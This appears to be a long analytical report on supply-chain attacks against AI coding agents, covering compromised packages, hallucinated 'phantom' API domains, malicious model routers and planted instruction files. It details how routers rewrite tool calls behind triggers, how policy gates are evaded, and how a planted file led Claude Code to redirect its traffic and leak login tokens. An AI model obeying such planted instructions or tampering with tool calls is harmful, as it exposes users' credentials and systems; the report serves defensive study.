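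A bug may have limited the damage from a call that got through on build machines. The Linux version of the trojan crashed if it was running in a container or a build job, but only after sending the attacker a list of files in several of the user's folders.

The network alert also came after other signs. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* puts the first detection at 00:05, when an automated scanner from Socket flagged plain-crypto-js, 16 minutes before the malicious axios release came out. In StepSecurity's own account, an analysis of the package raised the suspicion and the network alert independently confirmed it.

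Tenable, citing StepSecurity, also says the monitor detected contact with the attacker's server in over 12,000 projects. That is hard to believe, because the attack lasted three hours and StepSecurity says it has only about 15,000 open-source projects in its free tier. The figure may instead be the number of projects the monitor was watching.

No AI agent or agent tool is known to have been infected through axios. An agent could have been, since installing axios from npm without a fixed version during those three hours was enough.

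### LiteLLM: a domain that looked official

The LiteLLM compromise, a week earlier, was more closely related to AI agents. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in the same way. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that many engineers have it installed without choosing it, because frameworks for building agents and other programs around language models, such as CrewAI and DSPy, depend on it.

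Like changed-files, LiteLLM was compromised through an attack on another component. Its build job used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised, and through it they obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. According to a security advisory from Openwall (2026), the code collected data including server login keys, cloud credentials, database settings and users' command history. The code sent all of this to models.litellm.cloud.

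FutureSearch, the company that discovered the attack, confirmed that models.litellm.cloud was not part of LiteLLM's real infrastructure. The name was plausible, though, because LiteLLM connects to hosts that serve models, and someone skimming a log would probably overlook it.

Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, a repost of an analysis by the security company Snyk, gives the domain's registration date as 23 March 2026. It doesn't give the hour, so the domain could have been about 11 to 35 hours old at the first malicious release. A 24-hour block on new domains might therefore have expired just before the attack, while a 30-day block would still have been in force. A stable baseline would have flagged the host at any age, as long as it compared names exactly and didn't approve everything containing "litellm".

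Neither kind of check exposed the attack. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains that FutureSearch noticed it at 11:48 because a bug made the second malicious version keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on longer. According to Snyk, PyPI isolated the packages at about 13:38, three hours after the first upload.

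The malicious code here was in a library that common agent frameworks include, so agent software was affected, which isn't established for axios. But the attackers had written the destination into the library, so the destination would not have appeared in a transcript of an agent's reasoning.

### When the unfamiliar destination was harmless

StepSecurity has published several cases in which an alert turned out to have an innocent cause. It understandably presents them as successes, since it sells the monitor, but they are also the best evidence of the method's drawbacks.

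In early 2025, the monitor flagged calls from Docker, a tool for running software in containers, to an address at the storage provider Cloudflare. Docker's published list of destinations included a nearly identical address that lacked a string of 32 letters and digits in the middle. Sharma (2025) recounts in *Harden-Runner Flags Anomalous Outbound Call, Leading to Docker Documentation Update* that StepSecurity asked Docker about the address, and Docker added it to the list. Until then, customers could judge the address only by its resemblance to an official name, much as LiteLLM users would have had to judge models.litellm.cloud.

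The next case involved the same domain as the tj-actions attack. From 28 April 2025, jobs at several customers began contacting release-assets.githubusercontent.com. Akhigbe (2025), in *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to release-assets.githubusercontent.com Across Multiple Customers*, reports that GitHub had moved some downloads to a new host and meant the change to be permanent. GitHub also warned that other new hosts would appear under this domain from time to time, so customers should expect similar alerts.

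Akhigbe correctly took the simultaneous alerts as a sign of a change further up the supply chain. But a compromised component would produce the same pattern, because one altered action can reach thousands of jobs at once. The programs that called the new host were more informative than the timing. They were ordinary build tools downloading dependencies.

In July 2025, some of GitHub's build machines began contacting Microsoft addresses. Sharma (2025) explains in *How StepSecurity Harden Runner Detected Unexpected Microsoft Defender Installation* that GitHub had installed Microsoft's Defender security software on them by mistake. The alert from StepSecurity's monitor, Harden Runner, was only partly a false alarm, since nobody had meant the software to be there. The monitor blocked the calls for customers in block mode, and Sharma describes these teams as protected, though there was no attack.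 StepSecurity noticed the traffic within hours, but the installations continued until mid-August.

These posts don't give the total number of alerts, so readers can't tell from them what share are false. StepSecurity says it covers about 35 million builds a week, so even one false alert per 100,000 builds would mean about 350 a week across its customers. Customers can suppress an alert as a false positive or an acceptable risk, which keeps the list manageable but depends on someone judging each case correctly.

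StepSecurity could check whether Docker's and GitHub's new hosts were legitimate by asking the two companies, because its customers already trusted both. If the monitor flagged the shop's first call to ParcelPing, the shop could ask ParcelPing whether the host was legitimate, but an attacker running the service would also say yes.

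## API addresses invented by language models

A model that writes an API call from memory sometimes uses a domain that nobody has registered. While this phantom domain stays unregistered, the lookup fails and the agent never sends its request. If an attacker registers it, later requests reach the attacker's server with whatever keys or customer data they carry. Models certainly invent domains, but it is much less clear that criminals choose domains by studying what models invent, and nobody seems to have documented an agent sending data to such a domain.

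### Why an invented address looks right

A language model writes an address the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment. Addresses follow strong conventions. API hosts begin with "api", and hosts for billing pages begin with "billing". If the training data included a lot of code that calls ParcelPing, the model will probably reproduce the real host, api.parcelping.example. If it included little or none, the model may produce an address that only fits the convention, such as api.parcelping-sms.example. Generating the address doesn't involve looking it up, and the code looks equally tidy to the developer whether the address is real or invented.

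The wording of a prompt also affects how often a model suggests domains that anyone could register. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave four models programming questions from Stack Overflow. With the plain questions, 0.32% of the domains in Llama-3.1-8b's answers were available. The share rose to 4.58% when the prompt also demanded a package recommendation. An agent in the middle of a task is probably closer to the second case, because it needs an address to finish the code.

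Some of these domains once existed. GPT-4o-mini referred to camanjs.com, which used to belong to a JavaScript package that people still downloaded 433 times a week. The domain had expired and was for sale. The model hadn't invented the address, but anyone who bought the domain would still receive the traffic.

Whether an attacker can exploit a wrong address depends on which part is wrong. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how models judge domain names, defines the registrable domain as the part that somebody registers, after which the owner can normally create any subdomain under it. In api.parcelping.example/v1/send, the registrable domain is parcelping.example, "api" is a subdomain and "/v1/send" is a path. If the model gets only the path wrong, the request still goes to ParcelPing, which returns an error. If it makes up a subdomain of parcelping.example, the lookup fails, and an outsider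 normally can't create that subdomain. An attacker needs the model to invent the registrable domain itself, which the attacker can then register.

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a study published on 30 June 2026, describes how such an attack would work. The attacker asks models the kinds of questions developers ask, notes which unregistered domains recur in the answers, registers the most promising ones and waits. The attacker doesn't have to place text where an agent will read it, as they would with a malicious tutorial. The agent's code doesn't change either, but calls that failed before the domain was registered now succeed. If the server returns a believable reply, the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it, and the domain is too new to have a reputation.

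### Invented packages and wrong login pages

Researchers first noticed the problem in software packages. Models recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under the invented name, a practice known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated an earlier test by Spracklen and colleagues. In the earlier test, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. In the new test, five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0%, and the one open model among them did about as well as the others. The highest rates have fallen, but the lowest have hardly changed since 2024.

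All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could affect customers of several AI companies. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of the new owners uploaded malware. Churilov doesn't assume bad intent in the other cases, since researchers and defenders also reserve names.

Package catalogues have some protection that the domain system lacks, because a single organisation runs each catalogue and can ban names and delete malware for everyone at once. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, PyPI's existing rules left only 41 of the listed names open to registration. Domains come from many registries and registrars with different rules, and few would refuse to register parcelping-sms.example.

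In 2025, Netcraft, a company that finds and takes down phishing sites, studied web addresses rather than packages. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, its researchers asked models of the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using simple requests such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive. The brands therefore didn't control 34% of the domains, although Netcraft's headline applies that figure to the hostnames.

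Netcraft's test counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one user in three could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives the right address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its distinct answers are wrong. The 28 domains also include parked ones, which already have an owner. Still, the models sometimes answered ordinary questions about established companies with domains that a stranger could have bought.

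### What Unit 42 measured

Unit 42's study is far larger, with 685,339 prompts covering 913 brands, or about 750 per brand. To produce these, its software researched each brand's products, portals and developer pages, wrote questions about them and discarded near-duplicates.

Unit 42 tested the prompts on two unnamed models. It describes LLM1 as the "mini" version of a large provider's model, released in April 2025, and LLM2 as a "lite" version of another provider's, released in June 2025. It ran each prompt at three temperatures, which control how readily a model picks less likely fragments. The settings were 0.1 (nearly always the likeliest fragment), 0.7 and 1.5 (much more varied).

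The answers contained 2.1 million different URLs. Existing threat data flagged 13,229 of them, or 0.61%, as malicious, mostly for malware. Another 41,313 were "high risk", a category that includes parked domains and adult sites. These sites were already running, so a blocklist could stop an agent from calling the flagged ones. A further 809,455 URLs (37%) didn't resolve, meaning the lookup found no live site. From these, Unit 42 derived about 250,000 phantom domains that it says anyone could have registered.

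For LLM1, 44.6% of the URLs didn't resolve, compared with 27.5% for LLM2. Temperature mattered less than the choice of model. The share was 43.1% at the highest setting, 32.5% at the middle one and 34.6% at the lowest, so turning the temperature down to make a model more predictable is unlikely to eliminate invented addresses.

Unit 42 ranks phantom domains by how much an attacker would want them, using thermal hallucination persistence, a measure of how consistently a model produces the same domain as the temperature changes. A domain that appears only at a temperature of 1.5 may be a fluke that no customer will ever see, while one that also appears at 0.1 is close to the model's standard answer. The idea is sensible, but Unit 42 explains it only in words, with no formula or cut-off, so another team couldn't reproduce the ranking. Unit 42 also gives more weight to domains that both models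 invent, but doesn't report how many there were.

The 37% figure doesn't measure how often a model will invent an address in normal use. Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, including models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal marketplace's campaigns, which assumes that the page exists and that an outsider should know its address. The calculation also leaves out good behaviour, because Unit 42 ignored any answer in which a model gave no URL or admitted that it didn't know. As in Netcraft's test, a correct URL counts once even if the model gave it hundreds of times.

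These choices make sense for a company that wants to collect as many phantom domains as possible, as an attacker would, but they are unsuitable for estimating everyday risk. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells the defences that the article recommends.

### 87,600 domains or 250,000

The figure of 250,000 registrable domains is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Unit 42 sorts the 809,455 non-resolving URLs by which part the model made up. The model invented the path in 49.7% of them, on what Unit 42 calls a legitimate, registered domain, and a subdomain of an existing domain in 39.5%. Only 10.8%, about 87,600 URLs, had an unregistered root domain, which is the part someone could register.

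If that breakdown is right, there are at most 87,600 registrable domains, because each URL has only one domain. There are probably fewer, since several URLs can share a domain. The other 89.2% of URLs would not add to the count, because their domains already have owners.

The most likely explanation is that Unit 42 sorted the URLs by their shape. One of its examples is an address that begins with "admin." and so looks like an invented subdomain, but its parent domain was unregistered at the time and somebody later bought it. The path category also supports this explanation. A DNS lookup uses only the host name, so a wrong path on a working host can't make the lookup fail. At least some of the URLs in that category must therefore have had a host that didn't exist, unless Unit 42 also counted "page not found" errors as failures to resolve.

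If so, the 250,000 could be correct and the description of the categories wrong. Unit 42 would have to publish the list, or at least a count for each category, to settle the question. Until then, the article supports a range from below 87,600 up to 250,000. That is roughly 100 to 270 domains per brand, and more prompts would presumably have produced more domains.

### The domain registered 23 days after the prediction

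Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and monitored new registrations for matches. Its main example is a domain, whose name it withholds, that imitates the online marketplace of a national postal service. On 8 March 2026, when the domain was unregistered, the two models produced 13 URLs on it across all three temperatures. One prompt asked for the marketplace's payment test system, and the model returned an address that began with "sandbox" and ended with a complete API path. If an agent had written payment code from this answer, the code would have sent requests to a domain that anyone could still register.

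Someone bought it on 31 March, and Unit 42 detected the registration the same day. The buyer put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, bank transfers and identity document data. An operator could pass on victims' one-time passwords by hand, using a control panel named Montana Empire. Unit 42 also found a project folder and session logs from an AI coding assistant on the server. The attacker had used the assistant to copy the real shop pages, write the server code and build a control channel on Telegram.

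Unit 42 calls the 23 days between prediction and registration the "adversarial exploitation window". A positive number means that the defender predicted the name before anyone registered it. Unit 42 claims a lead of 18 to 51 days, although the shortest lead among the cases in its article is 23 days.

| Domain | Imitated organisation | Window | Purpose or history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name withheld | Postal marketplace | 23 days | Stole card and bank details |
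| Ends in "post-app.com" | National postal service | 51 days | Spread a malicious Android app |
| Ends in "-login.com" | Sports betting company | 45 days | Stole login details |
| Ends in "-es.org" | Rival betting company | 40 days | Same owner and template as the "-login.com" site |
| Ends in "empresas.com" | Regional European bank | 35 days | Somebody had registered it before |
| Ends in "business.com" | Bank in the United Arab Emirates | −11 months | Stole corporate IT logins |

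The window depends on when Unit 42 queried the models. One person or group registered the two betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, but their windows differ by five days. Both models had been available since mid-2025, so an attacker could have obtained the same names months before Unit 42 did. The 23 days are a fair measure of how much warning this watchlist gave, but they don't measure how long a phantom domain stays safe after a model begins to produce it.

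Unit 42 also argues that the attacker and Unit 42's own software reached the marketplace domain "via the same mechanism", a model's prediction. The logs as described don't establish this. They show that a coding assistant helped build the site, but Unit 42 doesn't report that the attacker asked the assistant, or any other model, for a domain name.

Phishers have long combined a brand with a word such as "login" or "business", a practice *ClaimMirage* lists as combosquatting. The five endings in the table seem to fit this pattern. People and models could both arrive at these names because they are obvious, without either having copied the other.

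With a big enough watchlist, some matches are almost certain. If people registered the watchlisted domains as often as they registered Churilov's invented package names, about 1% in six months, a list of 250,000 would produce 2,500 registrations. If one in ten were malicious, the share Interisle found for new generic domains as a whole, about 250 of those registrations would be malicious even if no attacker had consulted a model. This is only a rough check, because packages and domains are different markets, but it makes six published cases look unremarkable. A better test would compare the watchlist with an equally long list of names made by attaching common words to the same brands, but Unit 42 doesn't report such a comparison.

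The two bank domains are weaker evidence than the other four. The attacker registered the Emirati bank's domain on 1 April 2025, two months before LLM2's release, and the European bank's domain had an earlier owner. These facts weaken Unit 42's argument that the models can't have learned the names from their training data because both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains. Training data usually ends some months before a model's release, so the Emirati domain may well have been invented. The European one could have been memorized from training data, as with camanjs.com.

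All six sites targeted people, asking visitors to type in a password, pay a bill or install an app. Unit 42 doesn't show that any visitor came because a model had recommended the address. Its article nevertheless says that criminals are actively exploiting invented domains, and others have repeated the claim. OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, lists credential theft among the resulting harms. The entry is a machine-written summary of coverage of the same study, so it adds no independent confirmation.

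### The nearest case to an agent calling a false API

In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency through the trading site pump.fun, which offered no official API for trading. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT supplied an API address anyway, in code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to that address. The user spent several rounds debugging the script with ChatGPT, then ran it and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

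An attack through a phantom domain would look the same to the victim, but the model hadn't invented this address. Criminals had set up the API, called SolanaApis, and spread documentation for it across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of having been written with AI coding tools.

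The distinction affects the defence because SolanaApis left traces that investigators could find and report, such as tutorials and fake accounts, while a phantom domain leaves none until somebody registers it. Both kinds of mistake become more likely when a user asks for an API that doesn't officially exist, because any address the model gives is then wrong.

### Ordinary questions, newer models and web search

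Li and Gao's test is a better guide to ordinary coding than Unit 42's. Li and Gao started from 104,782 questions that programmers had asked and checked with the registrar GoDaddy whether the missing domains were available. On average, 1.67% to 3.35% of the domains in a model's code were invented or lapsed, depending on the model. In Unit 42's breakdown, invented root domains made up about 4% of all its URLs. These figures count different things, but they suggest a rate of a few per cent, well below the 37% for all non-resolving URLs.

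Li and Gao also found that the domains invented by different models overlapped by only 0.70% on average, which fits poorly with Unit 42's description of invented domains as "structurally inevitable". Churilov found much more overlap among newer models, at least for package names. On average, two models had both invented 22% of the names that either invented. Newer models may have grown more alike, or domains may vary more than package names. Where there is little overlap, an attacker would have to target the users of one model.

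All these tests of invented domains used models that are now old. Li and Gao's tests included GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Unit 42 tested two low-cost models that were 12 and 14 months old when its study came out. No published study seems to measure how often a leading 2026 model invents an API domain. Churilov's results for invented package names are the closest substitute, and they suggest that newer models still invent them in a few per cent of cases.

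Web search should help when an agent uses it, because the agent can copy ParcelPing's address from the documentation instead of guessing. A search engine also has no pages to show for a domain that doesn't exist. Churilov excludes agents with search from his study because retrieval could eliminate the inventions. But agents don't always search. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that several widely used coding agents, some running on 2026 models, fetched material from code repositories and add-ons whose names a model had made up.

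*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), a study of the add-ons known as skills, found that models repeated particular invented names in up to 7.8 out of 10 attempts. This supports Unit 42's idea that invented names persist better than Unit 42's own article does, but the evidence is for skills rather than domains.

Search can also lead the agent to a malicious page that does exist. When Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the first link was a phishing page on Google Sites. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and told it to check the safety of every address it used. On prompts chosen because they had already led models to produce scam addresses, its rate of malicious answers fell from 50% to 29%. That reduction is useful, but the test covered planted scams, so it doesn't show how much search would reduce invented addresses.

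### Checking, watching and buying addresses

The simplest defence is to compare an address with the provider's official documentation before any code runs. Someone at the shop, or a program, opens ParcelPing's developer pages from a link that didn't come from the model and checks that the registrable domain in the code exactly matches the one in the documentation. Using the provider's official client library gives similar protection because the library contains the address, so the model doesn't have to write it. The shop then needs to check that the model hasn't invented the library.

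If the documentation has no such API, as with pump.fun, the right response is to stop. The check will sometimes reject a real address because the documentation is incomplete, as it would have with the Docker host missing from Docker's own list. A match proves only that the address belongs to ParcelPing, not that ParcelPing can be trusted with the shop's customer data.

Asking a model to check its own recommendations reduced but did not eliminate invented packages in a test by Li and Gao. They used a sample of questions for which GPT-4o-mini had invented 7.5% of its recommendations. Telling it not to recommend anything that couldn't be found reduced the share only to 6.4%. Making it list its packages, confirm each one in a separate question and then rewrite the code reduced the share to 3.6%. Models may be even worse at judging addresses. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 disguised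 malicious URLs and reports that many of the disguises worked.

An outside program can do better by looking each name up. Li and Gao propose one that sits between the model and the developer and warns about domains that don't respond. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a similar system for packages, which makes the model try again when a name looks invented and eventually hands the task to another model. But a lookup alone catches a phantom domain only while it is unregistered, when a call would have failed anyway. Once an attacker owns the domain, it passes the check. The lookup is still worthwhile if it stops a false address from going into code that will run for years.

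A defender can keep a watchlist of phantom domains, monitor them for registration, and examine the owner and content as soon as one is registered. Unit 42 drops a domain from its list if the buyer turns out to be harmless, such as the brand itself. This approach can work even if Unit 42 is wrong about where attackers get their ideas, because a lookalike domain is worth catching regardless of who thought of it. Unit 42 doesn't report how many watchlisted domains were bought or how many of the buyers were malicious, so readers can't work out the error rate.

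Unit 42's list is also limited to 913 well-known brands. It is unlikely to include a small provider like ParcelPing, even though models probably know that provider's real address less well. Netcraft saw this pattern with login pages, where models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global companies. The shop could make its own small watchlist from failed DNS lookups on the machines where its agents run. Many of these lookups will come from typing errors or closed services, but if agents keep trying to reach a domain that doesn't exist, the shop should block it before somebody buys it.

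The provider can also buy the domains first. Netcraft considers this impractical because models will always invent more. Unit 42's totals suggest that there are at most a few hundred known domains per brand. At $10 to $15 each per year, 270 domains would cost about $2,700 to $4,100 a year. A bank could easily pay that, but a new API company might buy only the handful that models produce at low temperature. The provider would have to keep renewing these domains, and any old API domains it has retired, for as long as models keep suggesting them.

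CircleID notes that no technique has yet completely stopped models in use from inventing addresses. These defences can work even if models keep doing so, but each requires somebody to have checked, listed or bought the particular domain beforehand. Default deny doesn't require this, because it blocks every destination that nobody has approved, including phantom domains.

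## Intermediaries between an agent and its model

An agent calls its model's API more often than any other. The shop's agent might contact ParcelPing once, to test the new feature, but it contacts its model at every step. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent sends a list of its tools, the model replies with a tool call (a structured instruction, such as a command to run), and the agent carries out the call and sends back the result. Each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so whoever answers the requests sees nearly everything the agent has read.

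Many users reach the model through a router, which relays the requests and replies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes routers as a common way for coding agents to access models. A router lets users reach several providers with one key and can move requests to another model when the first is unavailable. Some users also turn to routers because providers restrict access or charge too much where they live. Routers range from Amazon Bedrock, a large cloud service, to resellers on Chinese marketplaces.

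### What a router can read and change

Suppose the developer at the shop buys cheap model access from a reseller and enters its address. One step of the ParcelPing job might then go like this:

1. The agent sends a request to the router. It contains the developer's instructions, parts of the shop's code and the order-system key from the project's settings.
2. The router checks the key that it issued to the shop, picks one of its own accounts with a provider and forwards the request under that account.
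3. The model replies with a tool call to install "requests", a popular Python library.
4. The router changes the name to "reqeusts", a package that an attacker has published, and returns the reply.
5. The agent installs the wrong package and sends the output to the router with its next request.

The misspelt package is an example from *Your Agent Is Mine*, an April 2026 study of routers. Crosley (2026) examines the study in detail in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The altered tool call is still a valid instruction for a tool the agent has, and the agent has no original to compare it with. The package comes from PyPI, as expected, so a check on the download's domain would pass it. If the router only copies the order-system key, it changes nothing, and the shop has no way to notice. Some customers also supply their own provider key, so the router holds that key too. *Rewriting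 the Response Path* (2026) studies this arrangement.

Encryption protects the connection from the agent to the router and the separate connection from the router to the provider, but the router itself can read the whole message. Even certificate pinning, where a program accepts only one particular certificate, can confirm only that the agent reached the router the developer chose. It can't show whether the router changed the model's reply.

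There may also be more than one router. In an example that Crosley takes from the study, a developer buys from a reseller on the marketplace Taobao, the reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, and the aggregator reaches the model's host through OpenRouter. All four can read and alter the messages, but the developer configured only the reseller, and the shop's network records show only the reseller. A monitor might flag the first contact with the reseller, but after that the reseller is part of the baseline, even if it later starts sending the shop's requests through another intermediary.

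### How 428 routers behaved

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who runs a router or has taken control of one. The attacker doesn't need to break encryption, because the user has voluntarily sent the traffic to the router. The paper describes two basic attacks, rewriting tool calls and copying secrets. One refinement of the first attack swaps a package name, and another waits for a trigger before rewriting anything.

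The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account on each router and ran a coding agent in an isolated sandbox, using tasks that produce ordinary commands and package installations. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases.

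To detect theft, the researchers let canary credentials pass through the routers. A canary is a working key whose owner monitors it for use by anyone else. They used keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50. They counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled, and they counted an AWS key only if somebody later used it.

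| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Some of these may be the same routers, so between 18 and 27 misbehaved, or 4% to 6% of the sample.

Because of these two triggers, the shop could have tested either router for an afternoon and found nothing wrong. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered only sessions on projects written in Rust or Go, and only if the agent was in "YOLO mode", where it runs commands without asking for approval.

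These counts are minimums for the routers in the sample, because the tests may not have set off every trigger and would have missed a router that copied the AWS key to use later. But most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates. The study left out enterprise services and didn't test OpenRouter or LiteLLM. The 4% to 6% figure therefore isn't a rate for routers in general, and it provides no evidence about Amazon Bedrock.

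The study also cannot show that paying makes a router safer. With one case among 28 paid routers, the true rate of injection among similar routers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. None of the paid routers used an AWS key, but even if paid routers did so as often as free ones, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time. A router in the table may also have only passed on changes made by another router further along the chain. Its customers are harmed either way, but dropping that router might not remove the attacker.

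### Honest routers with dishonest suppliers

In a second part of the study, Liu, Shou and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Others used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage), and the researchers could see into more than seven Codex sessions. Crosley notes that the researchers can't always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain reused the key.

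They also set up deliberately insecure routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, after which other people's routers began to send real traffic through the decoys. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without approval, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have altered a command and had it run unapproved. The 91% figure covers only users whose traffic had ended up on insecure routers, and they may be less careful than most.

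A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, saw something similar with a single decoy. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) reports that scanners found the decoy, somebody relabelled it with the names of popular models, and directories listed it as a free service. It then received a real coding session, including the conversation history. The developer may not have known that the "free model" was a trap, because the listing gave it a familiar name.

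A company can avoid unknown operators by hosting its own router, often with LiteLLM. One machine then holds all the provider keys, which is a risk even without a hijacked release like the one in March 2026. Crosley describes a flaw, CVE-2026-84377, that let any logged-in user of a LiteLLM router make it send those keys to an address the user chose. The software rejected some dangerous settings in requests but let others through, including any nested inside other fields. LiteLLM's developers released fixes in August 2026. In such an attack, the router itself would make the first contact with the unfamiliar destination, so a monitor on the agent's machine wouldn't record it.

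### Three defences and what they cost

To test defences, Liu, Shou and colleagues built a malicious router and connected four agent programs to it, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a reply had changed on the way. They accepted the format of the altered tool calls in 100% of cases for rewritten commands and 99.6% for swapped packages. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the commands, so these figures don't measure how many ran. *Router-Side Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a later study by Fu and colleagues in which four coding agents had a baseline defence success rate of zero.

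The researchers then tried three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. The percentages below are for attacks blocked or flagged.

| Defence | Rewritten commands | Swapped packages | Triggered attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | Blocks 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | Flags 6.7% of harmless commands |
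| Local log | 0% | 0% | 0% | About 1.26 KB per entry |

The policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It has to check both, since a list of domains alone would let a misspelled package name like "reqeusts" through. All of its false alarms involved installers on unlisted mirror sites (alternative download servers). At a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, an agent that runs 300 commands a day would have about three wrongly blocked, which seems tolerable.

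But an attacker who knows about the gate can easily avoid it. In a test of such attacks, every sample got past the gate when the attacker either hosted the malicious file on an approved domain, much as the tj-actions attacker used GitHub, or hid it in a script already on the machine. The 100% in the table therefore applies only to attackers who do not try to get round the gate. The researchers also wrote all the samples themselves.

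Anomaly screening scores each tool call on signs such as risky command patterns. At its usual setting, it would raise about 20 false alarms a day for the same agent. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost no swapped packages. After an incident, the shop can use the log to find which sessions and credentials passed through a router, but the log doesn't stop attacks. It needs little storage, at just over a gigabyte per million entries, though the shop should remove secrets from the entries first to avoid storing another copy of them.

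Other researchers want to change the router itself. Xie and colleagues propose a router that runs inside protected hardware, so that the client can verify the part that handles its data. The provider wouldn't have to change anything, but the router's operator would have to adopt the design, and an operator who makes money from stolen keys won't adopt it. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone can't solve the problem and that each protective measure must immediately benefit users, routers and providers. It describes a prototype compatible with LiteLLM and reports that the added overhead is acceptable.

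### When a planted file changes the address

Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for its customers, showed in October 2026 that text from outside can also change where an agent sends its model traffic. When a coding agent starts, it looks in the current folder for an instruction file, which developers normally use to explain how a project works. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever found a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer. The file targeted Codex and led it to try to install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click.

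That file didn't redirect any model traffic. Forever's researchers wrote a second file to test whether Claude Code had a similar weakness. In about half of their tests, Claude Code followed the file and changed the setting that holds the model's address, so its requests went to a server the researchers controlled. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes the customer's file as stealing login tokens too, but Help Net Security's more detailed account attributes the theft only to the researchers' file. So far, the redirection has been shown only in the researchers' tests and has no known victims.

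Each redirected request carried the user's login token. The researchers sent a captured token to Anthropic's real service and took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. When Claude Code next started in the same folder, their server could also pose as the model and send it commands to run outside the sandbox. In about a fifth of tests, they ran code within the original session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent.

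The press accounts differ on what the 50% refers to. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) applies it to running the attacker's code, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* applies it to the whole chain of events. Help Net Security applies it to the change of address, which fits better with the lower figure for running code in the same session. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts. It says Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, but not whether anyone did so in the tests.

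A person's approval may not add much protection. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever discusses a different attack and says developers always choose to trust a project because the agent is unusable otherwise. He says the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user". This is probably too sweeping, but a prompt people must accept before they can work is a weak safeguard.

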